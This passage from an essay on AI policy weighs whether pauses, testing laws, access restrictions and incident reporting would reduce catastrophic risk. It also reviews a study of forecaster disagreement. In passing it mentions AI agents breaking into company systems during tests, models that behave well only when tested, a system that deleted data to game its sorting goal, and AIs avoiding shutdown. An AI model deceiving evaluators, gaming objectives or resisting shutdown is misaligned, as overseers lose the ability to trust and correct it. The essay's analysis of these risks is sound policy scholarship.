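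Belrose thinks almost all the risk from AI that pursues the wrong goals comes from sudden jumps like this. When progress is gradual, researchers can use a well-tested generation of models to help check the next one, and have time to correct mistakes. In a sudden jump, they may get only one attempt.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. By the same formula, computing power per dollar would grow by a factor of only 1.7 in two years and 1.15 in six months. Companies might also stockpile chips and find better training methods during the pause, although investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for new models. Lifting the pause in stages would soften the jump. Belrose doubts that governments would manage this, because pressure to end the pause would grow as other countries caught up.

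She also expects a pause to damage alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, by confining it to existing models. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and she thinks their mostly theoretical work achieved very little. That period is a weak comparison for a pause today, because researchers would still have models much more capable than GPT-4 to study. Even if research did stall, the pause would fail rather than backfire, because researchers would gain time they couldn't use.

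Events since 2023 partly support her argument and partly weaken it. AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, and researchers could observe this only because developers had built agents capable of it. That supports her view that safety research needs advanced models. But she also thought alignment was going well and could hardly imagine a more aligned model than GPT-4, and the break-ins make it harder to be confident that alignment will keep up without a slowdown.

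The AI Futures Project accepts that chips left idle under an international agreement are a danger, calling them "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast AI progress if the agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which seems to mean that each side could destroy the other's chips if that happened.

For a slowdown in the United States alone, the group suggests limiting how companies use their chips. In the strictest version, companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. In a milder one, at least 70% would go to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning money, but they would also keep their chips, which they could switch to training as soon as the rule ended. The group also warns that companies might generate training data in advance.

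Another rule in the same proposal targets the jump more directly. Companies could use an AI in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI was improving, the further the AI they were using would be behind the frontier, so the rule would slow research most when a jump was most likely. The group's forecasts of this effect come from its own model of AI progress. Researchers have measured the improvement in chips, but nobody has seen a jump in AI after a pause.

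### Restricting who can use powerful AI

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case against restricting access to powerful AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call such restrictions "nonproliferation", a term that covers chip export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models.

They worry that such policies leave only a few companies in the market. If thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. They also worry that attackers can ignore a licensing rule while defenders obey it. Google has added language models to "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to find its bugs. A rule that took such models away from defenders would leave more bugs for attackers to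 find.

They also think that governments that rely on keeping models scarce will neglect defences that still work after a model leaks, such as email filters and the screening of DNA orders. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their employees can study those models in depth.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the opposite policy, promoting competition and open models, could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) harder to control. They think it would help if AI remains a tool that people use and misuse, but they recommend promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from superintelligence could therefore accept their whole argument about misuse and still favour restrictions.

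Their newer essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), argues that restrictions gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more time, governments would have to control open models, paid access to closed ones and perhaps published research. The essay compares this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption, when it limited exports of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

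The encryption case is good evidence that restricting a technology can weaken defences. But encryption mostly protects people, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a closer precedent, automated tools for finding flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and have been free for anyone to use, and they came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds brought down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that restricting advanced AI might help in the short run.

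That concession brings their view close to that of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years, so a permanent restriction would become more invasive and less effective every year. But a short delay gives hospitals, power companies and others an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. Toner says her argument doesn't apply to limits on the most advanced systems or to the risk of AI taking over. She also doubts that the buffer would be enough if AI advances very fast.

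Restriction has been tried at least once. According to Lawfare, in 2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model because of cyber risks, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Defenders and attackers both lost access. Judging whether this backfired would require comparing the flaws defenders failed to fix in those weeks with the attacks the restrictions prevented. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

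Someone can oppose restrictions without thinking the danger is small. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will resemble earlier technologies, but says their policy conclusions are probably right. It argues that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Power over AI is also a fixed hazard, since it can be dangerous even if AI itself is not. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. It considers limits on computing power less open to this abuse, because they apply to every company equally and make corruption easier to spot. Leaving the companies in charge also concentrates power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Amodei is proposing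 rules for a race his own company is winning.

### False assurance and weak rules

A pass certificate does more harm the more customers stop monitoring their models because of it. Suppose, in another invented example, that customers' monitoring halves the risk from every model, so the 5% baseline would be 10% without it. If the customers responsible for a tenth of the risk stop monitoring, the total rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%. A test that removes 10% of that leaves 4.95%, so the law barely helps. If the customers responsible for a fifth of the risk stop, the total rises to 6%, and the same test leaves 5.4%, which is higher than the baseline, so the law has backfired.

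Test results can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. This example shows only that a product can pass a test and then fail. A law requiring tests would backfire only if hospitals also dropped other precautions because of the result, and if this did more harm than the test prevented by catching dangerous models.

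A weak rule could also take the place of a better one. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-run system would have outside assessors estimate the risk of each company's work and keep it below a legal limit. In the group's example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under the system, with three companies each allowed roughly 1% a month. At that rate, the cumulative risk would reach 40% in about 17 months.

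If the assessors underestimated the risk by half, each company would actually be adding 2% a month, and the total over those 17 months would be about 65%. Most of the benefit would be gone, though the official figures would still look fine. This would be a failure rather than a backfire, since 65% is still lower than 75%. It would become a backfire if the reassuring figures kept the government from adopting something that worked better. The group itself expects companies to press the assessors for favourable results, and warns that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

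Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more ordinary way for a rule to block improvement. If a law distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others, a company that adds partial human oversight may face the same duties as one with no oversight, which gives it less reason to add any.

OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 is mild evidence against the idea that weak laws keep out stronger ones. But it took the attack on Hugging Face to prompt that request, and a government that waits for an attack before strengthening a law may suffer the harm the law was meant to prevent.

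### Whether doing nothing can backfire

Supporters of regulation often reply that inaction is dangerous too. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, says that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that "delay carries its own risks". In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project compares AI with Covid-19 in early March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan and others thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about. The group argues that people shouldn't act as if a danger were absent just because they are very uncertain about it.

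The reply is right about the danger but can lead to double counting, because the baseline risk already includes everything that might go wrong if nobody adopts the measure. Someone who multiplies *p* by *e* to get a law's benefit, and then adds the danger of not having the law, counts the same danger twice.

Waiting has a separate drawback if it makes later measures less effective. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and training inspectors takes time. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government planning to slow AI down at some threshold might change its mind or fail to notice the threshold in time, which is one reason to prepare early. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Preparing the tools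 avoids most of the ways an actual pause could backfire, although a government might then use them too soon.

Suppose Ben's 5% risk is spread evenly over ten years. If the testing law removes 10% of the risk but starts three years late, it can act only on the remaining 3.5%, so it removes 0.35 percentage points instead of 0.5. Suppose instead that Ben thinks the law is equally likely to lower the risk by 10% or raise it by 10%. Adopting it for the whole decade would leave the expected risk unchanged. If he could learn within three years which effect the law has, and then adopt it only if it lowers the risk, the expected reduction would be half of 0.35, or 0.175 points.

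He can get the same expected reduction by adopting the law now and repealing it after three years if it raises the risk, because the possible gain and loss in those first years cancel out. This costs more than waiting, but it may be the only way to learn whether the law raises the risk, since nobody can observe how hospitals respond to certificates until the certificates exist. Adopting the law now makes sense only if parliament would repeal a harmful law.

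### Who should have to prove what

Belrose puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of her essay objected that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI has a significant chance of causing one has already met most of that burden. The objection answers her comparison with other technologies, but it shows only that *p* is large, not that a pause would lower it. If a pause would raise *p* in proportion to its size, a large *p* is a reason to avoid the pause.

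Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a stronger justification if a measure responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The testing law responds to harms that haven't happened yet, but parliament would pass it in the normal way. Whether it restricts people who aren't directly responsible depends on the catastrophe. A developer is directly responsible if it loses control of its model, but not if a terrorist misuses the model.

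People who predict a backfire also need evidence, because they too are making a claim about cause and effect. If the pause removes 10% of the risk, it can raise the risk overall only if its other effects multiply the remaining risk by more than 1.11. Catastrophes are too rare to settle the question, but both sides can look for evidence about the intermediate steps, such as whether researchers move abroad or customers stop monitoring.

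The case for asking more of the measure's supporters is strongest when governments couldn't easily undo the harm. A law requiring companies to report incidents restricts little, and parliament can repeal it. A worldwide moratorium might need inspectors with lasting power over every large data centre, and ending it suddenly could cause the jump that Belrose fears.

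## The argument that efficacy decides more choices than risk size

The argument that many choices about AI policy turn on efficacy more than on the size of the risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure is worth adopting only if the reduction in risk it is expected to bring is worth more than it costs.
2. For many proposed measures, the break-even risk lies outside the range of risk estimates in dispute, so settling the size of the risk would change few votes.
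3. For the same measures, estimates of efficacy lie on both sides of break-even, and some are zero or negative.
4. Settling the efficacy of these measures would therefore change more votes than settling the size of the risk.

The first premise is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The other two concern particular measures and the people who disagree about them, so they can be true of some measures but not others.

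### Why the spread of estimates doesn't settle it

The available numbers suggest that people disagree more about risk than about efficacy, which undercuts the simplest version of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts in the 2022 tournament was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters. The efficacies implied by surveys of experts differed by a factor of less than two. Since the benefit of a measure depends on *p* × *e*, a hundredfold disagreement about *p* will usually outweigh a twofold disagreement about *e*.

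Efficacy can still decide more votes, because two people whose risk estimates differ a hundredfold may both fall on the same side of the break-even point, and because a measure can have no effect or even increase the risk. As a measure's cost falls toward zero, even people with low risk estimates will eventually support it if they think it helps. People who think it is useless or harmful will still vote against it at any cost above zero. So the cheaper a measure is, the more the vote depends on whether voters think it helps at all.

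By contrast, efficacy doesn't affect the decision when a measure costs more than *p* × *L*, because the measure isn't worth adopting even if it removes the whole risk.

### Three measures

The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The table shows how effective three measures would have to be at each end of that range. The testing law and the two-year pause cost the same as before. The third measure, a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, has an invented cost of 0.0001% of *L*, or about $65 million a year for ten years at Shulman and Thornley's valuation.

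| Measure | Cost (share of *L*) | Efficacy needed if the risk is 12% | Efficacy needed if the risk is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.04% |
| Testing law | 0.01% | 0.08% | 4% |
| Two-year pause | 0.2% | 1.7% | 80% |

The size of the risk affects the vote only of someone whose estimate of efficacy falls between the last two columns.

Neither dispute would change many votes on whether to require incident reports. A reporting law that removed one part in 2,500 of the risk would be worth its cost even if the risk were only 0.25%, so the second premise holds. The third is doubtful, because the law would have to be almost completely useless not to be worth its cost. It might be that useless. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the European duty to report depends on how regulators interpret "serious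 incident". The United States has had the same trouble with cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them, a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A narrow definition could mean that regulators never hear about near misses. But most people who notice this problem will want a better definition rather than no law.

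The testing law fits the argument better. If its efficacy is 10%, everyone in the range should vote for it. If dangerous models nearly always pass, or if certificates make customers careless, everyone should vote against it. People disagree about which of these is true, so the third premise holds. The second holds only when the efficacy is outside the band from 0.08% to 4%, and a badly designed law could easily fall inside it. The Institute for Security and Technology was commenting on a framework for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. Under that framework, the centre couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. If the centre finishes only half its tests in time, and developers hold back only half of the models that fail, an efficacy of 10% falls to 2.5%. The law is then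 still worth adopting for someone who puts the risk at 12%, but not for someone who puts it at 0.25%.

The second premise fails for the two-year pause. Almost any positive efficacy a reasonable person might suggest is between 1.7% and 80%, so the size of the risk matters to nearly everyone who thinks a pause would help.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a similar result in a very different way. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because it would cure ageing. On those figures, launching it at once gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. The more realistic question is how long to wait while researchers make it safer. If one person in 40 dies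 each year and the initial risk is 20%, a year's delay has to remove about a tenth of that risk to be worthwhile. If the initial risk is 5%, the delay has to remove nearly half of it. Below about 2.4%, even a delay that removed all of the risk wouldn't be worthwhile.

These numbers depend on a very optimistic assumption about medicine and on leaving out future generations. Someone who counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that the acceleration Bostrom argues for is abhorrent in present circumstances. Growiec and Prettner use a planner who values the loss differently. They find that it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove even a risk of roughly 1%, the level they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. Whether a measure counts as a large sacrifice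 therefore depends on what people think they would lose from a catastrophe and from waiting.

Among people who already think the risk is high, the argument about a pause is about whether it would reduce that risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems. This justifies delay only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around that condition. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no AI milestone by more than 12 months.

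In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 17.2 months to do this. It has at most 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises. If productivity is about a fifth above that minimum, one of his schedules would lower the risk from 75% to 8%.

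Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan fits his value to the AI Futures Project's judgments. In his model, a pause can also do harm. Each month that an existing AI model stays in use carries some danger, so if safety research achieved nothing, a pause would add months of danger without making the next AI model safer. Two people could accept the 75% figure and still disagree about whether a year's delay would remove most of the risk or slightly increase it.

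### Choosing between measures

Many policy decisions are about which measure to adopt, not whether to adopt one, and for these the case for efficacy is stronger than the table suggests. Suppose a government can fund only one of two measures, which cost the same and are aimed at the same catastrophe. It should choose the first if *p* × *e*₁ is greater than *p* × *e*₂, and *p* cancels out. Ada's and Ben's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten, but if they agree about the efficacies, they should choose the same measure. If the costs differ, they should rank the measures by efficacy per dollar, which doesn't involve *p* either.

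The cancellation fails if the measures act on different dangers. Screening DNA orders reduces the risk from engineered viruses but does little about an AI that escapes human control. Suppose someone thinks loss of control is ten times as likely as an engineered pandemic, and equally bad. They should prefer screening to a measure against loss of control only if the share of pandemic risk that screening removes is more than ten times the share of loss-of-control risk that the other measure removes. The choice then depends heavily on the relative size of the two risks, though still not on their total.

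People who are worried about AI seem to find this kind of choice hard. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh writes that some proposals look great at first but fail when he traces their effects through a detailed scenario. He finds near-term policy confusing apart from two recommendations, whereas Noahpinion published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two lists may have different purposes. But Marsh is clearly unsure what the proposals would do, and a higher estimate of the risk wouldn't resolve that.

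### When one belief drives both estimates

One belief often shapes people's answers about both risk and efficacy, which the argument treats as separate questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt on the grounds that alignment is probably difficult and that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Anyone who believes this will rate the risk as high, expect little from testing and see more value in a moratorium. Someone who thinks AI is fairly easy to make safe will rate the risk as low, trust the tests and doubt that a moratorium would add much.

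Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 12%, the testing law's efficacy at 0.05% and the pause's efficacy at 30%. An optimist puts the risk at 0.25% and the efficacy of each measure at 10%. With the costs in the table, the pessimist votes for the pause and against the testing law, and the optimist does the opposite. If the pessimist accepted only the optimist's risk estimate, he would stop supporting the pause but still oppose the testing law. If he accepted only the optimist's efficacy estimates, he would support both. They therefore disagree about the testing law because of efficacy and about the pause because of the size of the risk.

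In practice, a legislator probably couldn't change one estimate and leave the other alone. Suppose she puts the risk at 1.5% and the efficacy of both the testing law and the pause at 10%, and supports only the law. Researchers then show that dangerous models can usually recognise a test and behave well during it. She cuts her estimate of the law's efficacy to 0.2%, but she also raises her estimate of the risk to 3%, because companies already rely on similar tests. She now opposes the law and supports the pause. Both votes changed because of the same finding, and it would be arbitrary to attribute that to efficacy alone.

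This is a serious objection to the conclusion as it stands. It suggests that it is often most useful to study the belief behind both estimates, such as how hard it is to make an AI system safe. But it doesn't make p(doom) a better guide to policy, because you can't tell from the pessimist's 12% that he opposes the testing law.

Pessimism about safety research can lead to opposite policies. In Bostrom's model, slow progress in safety usually favours launching superintelligence sooner, because people die during the delay and safety improves little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. A temporary pause needs both enforcement and productive research, while a permanent ban needs only enforcement.

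### Paying to make a weak measure work

Ben would pay for more inspectors to enforce the testing law, because a large risk can justify spending on a measure that works badly. Jones's model illustrates how the required effectiveness falls as the risk grows. His baseline assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk. If the extinction risk is 0.25%, spending anything is worthwhile only if spending a year's GDP would remove about half of that removable part. The requirement falls to about 15% at a risk of 1%, and to about 3% at a risk of 5%.

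However, the requirement never reaches zero, and money helps with some weaknesses more than others. A testing body that misses its deadlines can hire more staff, but extra staff running the same tests may achieve nothing if models behave well only while being tested. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that safety mechanisms have to pass through fallible bottlenecks, that the same bottlenecks limit attempts to repair the damage afterwards, and that they may be impossible to overcome fully, whatever the effort. This is a reason to doubt that any measure could remove the whole risk, but it leaves open that some measures could remove a substantial part of it. The paper accepts that ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a known threat, can be valuable.

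A government deciding whether to pay for improvements therefore has to estimate both the size of the risk and what the extra money would achieve. The objection is right that a measure's efficacy isn't fixed. It shows that efficacy interacts with the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that an estimate of the risk can replace an estimate of efficacy.

### Precaution

Some people think governments should act against a possible catastrophe without first agreeing on its probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Every median estimate in the expert surveys is far above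 that limit.

Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its boosters. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned against launching in the cold. After NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the rate at about one in 100. *Challenger* is a powerful example of ignoring a risk, but there was little doubt about the remedy, since waiting for a warmer day would have avoided the danger from cold seals. The dispute was therefore almost entirely about *p*. People who agree that even a small risk from AI warrants concern still have to find a remedy that works as well as delaying the launch would have.

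Price also considers the objection that his principle would forbid nearly everything, because someone can always claim a tiny chance of disaster. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI itself, but the same low bar ought to apply to catastrophes that a measure might cause, such as a worldwide enforcement body turning into a permanent tyranny.

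The legal scholar Matthew Tokson relies on a more formal rule called "maximin", which means choosing the option with the best worst case. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he says that many scholars of regulation accept this approach when a new technology creates a non-trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds. He concludes that meaningful regulation of AI is better than waiting for precise numbers. He points out that governments have acted on rough estimates before, over climate change, pandemics and genetic modification.

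Maximin doesn't support the testing law if it is applied literally to outcomes, because the worst outcome is a catastrophe with or without the law, and the law adds the cost of the tests. It favours the law only if it is used to compare the highest plausible risk under each option. Suppose the risk without the law is between 0.25% and 12%, and the law's efficacy is between 1% and 10%. The highest risk is then 12% without the law and 11.88% with it, a reduction easily worth a cost of 0.01% of *L*. But if the efficacy might be as low as −1%, the highest risk with the law is 12.12%, and the law fails under maximin.

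Neither calculation uses the low estimates of risk. Maximin therefore ends the dispute between people who put the risk at 0.25% and people who put it at 12%, but leaves the dispute about whether the law helps. Tokson's own statement of the rule requires that the law help, because he says regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. He gives reasons to think the risk is meaningful, but says much less about whether regulation would reduce it.

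Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about its probability. If courts accepted this, a government could no longer defend inaction by citing a low probability of extinction, but it would still have to choose which regulation to adopt, and that depends on what would work. Druzin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires a way to deactivate some AI systems safely, but they consider it debatable how well such mechanisms work in practice.

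### Whether the probabilities should count at all

Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond the claim that efficacy matters more than risk size. They argue that governments shouldn't use probabilities of AI extinction at all, because no forecaster can justify one to a sceptic. Insurers can point to past accidents, but nothing much like extinction by AI has ever happened. Nobody has recorded a huge asteroid impact either, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one from counts of small impacts and well-understood physics. AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can check how good that judgment is.

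They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates very small risks. If they forecast different events, each would need around 100 million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to score better under a common scoring rule. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far too many to be practical. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars could be wrong about extinction by a factor of a thousand without anyone being able to tell.

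They also object on political grounds, arguing that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open-weight models, for instance, owes an explanation to the companies and users who lose by it, and a forecaster's 10% risk estimate doesn't provide one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible".

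Those measures have a break-even risk of zero, and there may be quite a few of them. *Radical Optionality* claims that some "win-win" proposals would reduce risk with no meaningful effect on innovation, and recommends building up the government's ability to regulate while avoiding heavy rules for now. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests keeping the expensive steps in reserve by setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and moving resources away from that research only if companies cross them.

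A strict rule that a policy's break-even risk must be zero, though, excludes too much. It rules out the testing law, which has a break-even risk of 0.1% if the tests work. The benefit of a law with working tests is 2.5 times its cost if the risk is 0.25%, and 120 times if the risk is 12%. A government that rejected such a law because nobody could prove which figure was right would be making an expensive mistake in either case.

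Tokson disputes that the probabilities are baseless. He would split extinction into steps and estimate the probability of each from precedents. These include AI systems that already beat people at chess and Go, systems that pursued the wrong goal (one trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it, because that was fastest), and animals that died out when a more capable species arrived. Such precedents make each step easier to discuss, but the final number is still imprecise because multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

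A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends the numbers on different grounds in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that stated probabilities show who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones. They object that a good record on milestones is weak evidence about extinction.

Englander made the most damaging reply in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" if forecasts about AI extinction are so unreliable. That is also a claim about the probability of an event with no precedent. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they have described specific ways restrictions do harm,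 such as weakening defenders. But supporters of restrictions have done the same for the benefits, and nobody has measured how the harms and benefits compare.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply to estimates of efficacy too, because the share of extinction risk that a testing law removes is no easier to observe than the risk itself. But a regulator can check some of the steps by which the law is supposed to reduce risk. It could plant dangerous behaviour in 50 models, mix them with 50 harmless ones, and count how many of the dangerous models the testers catch. If they caught only three, Ada and Ben would both have a strong reason to vote against the law. Catching all 50 wouldn't prove that the law prevents catastrophes, since real dangers may be better hidden than planted ones.

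## Why experts disagree over policy

Ada and Ben are imaginary, so they can show only how a disagreement might work. To learn what divides real experts, a researcher needs each expert's risk estimate and opinion on a specific measure. If nearly everyone who wants the measure rates the risk as high, and nearly everyone who opposes it rates the risk as low, their different risk estimates probably explain the disagreement. If people with the same estimate still split over the measure, they must disagree about something else, such as whether it would work or what it would cost.

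The AI Impacts survey collected researchers' estimates of AI risk and their preferences about the pace of AI development. Its published totals don't show how individual researchers combined these answers, but at least 17% must have put the risk at 10% or more without preferring a slower pace, since 51% rated the risk that high and only 34% preferred a slower pace. That is about a third of those who gave the higher risk estimates. These researchers may doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer, or they may think the drawbacks of delay would be too great.

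### Two groups far apart on the risk

After the 2022 tournament failed to bring AI experts and superforecasters into agreement, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating 11 people who were worried about AI. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

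The sceptics and the worried group started with very different estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median was 0.10% and the worried group's was 25%. Two months later the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

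The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. Of the roughly 250 that they and the organisers came up with, the best for reducing disagreement was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the dispute is therefore about what happens after 2030, or about which kinds of argument to trust. The worried group gave more weight to long chains of theoretical reasoning, which the sceptics distrusted.

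Rosenberg and colleagues did not report which policies the participants wanted. But some of the candidate cruxes were about whether a particular measure would be in place by 2030. For each one, the participants estimated how likely that was and what the risk by 2100 would be if it happened. Together with their overall risk estimates, these answers imply what the risk would be if it didn't. The table gives the medians for four of the measures. The last row refers to a list of policy ideas for the United States by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

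| Event by 2030 | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| American rule requiring tests before deployment | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% | 22.2% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
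| Muehlhauser's policies | 20% | 22.9% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Two groups whose risk estimates differed by a factor of about 200 both said that required testing would leave their forecasts unchanged. They disagreed much more about whether testing would be required by 2030. The worried group's median probability was 80%, and the sceptics' was 10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered what they could infer about the world in 2030 from a measure's adoption, so the second row doesn't imply an efficacy of zero. If the American government required tests only after an alarming accident, the accident would push a forecast up while the tests pushed it down. The participants also spent no more than about ten minutes on each of these questions. On a different question, the worried group's median risk if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events was 37% after ten minutes'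 thought and 17% when they were asked to spend an hour on it.

With those cautions, the pause is an example of a measure on which the size of the risk matters most. The worried group's median is almost 13 percentage points lower with the pause than without it, and the sceptics' is 0.01 points lower. If a six-month pause cost a quarter as much as the two-year pause in the earlier examples, or 0.05% of *L*, the worried group should want it and the sceptics shouldn't. The groups also appear to disagree about efficacy, since the reduction is 59% for the worried group and about 10% for the sceptics. But if the worried group accepted the 10%, the pause would still lower their estimate by about 2.2 points, more than 40 times its cost. If the sceptics accepted the 59%, it would lower theirs by 0.059 points, barely enough to cover the cost. The sceptics' 10% is also very uncertain, because it rests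 on a difference of only 0.01 points.

One sceptic would probably reject this analysis. This participant wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, which are close to the groups' own medians of 1% and 32%. For this participant, both chances are well above the break-even risk of whatever response he or she had in mind, as the second premise of the efficacy argument claims. But this is only one person's opinion, and the sceptic didn't specify the response.

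### Timing, and trust in other people

The groups were much closer about the distant future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. People who agree fairly closely about how dangerous AI is can therefore want different policies because they expect the danger at different times. Someone who expects it four centuries from now has little reason to want a six-month pause this decade.

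Part of the gap in risk estimates is also a disagreement about policy measures. Rosenberg and colleagues list differing expectations about how well society will respond as one of the main reasons for the gap. Several sceptics argued that people would stop or restrain harmful AI as the threat grew. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown had started to look more likely. Yet the worried participants had often said that adopting particular policies would hardly change their estimates, which Rosenberg and colleagues say seems inconsistent.

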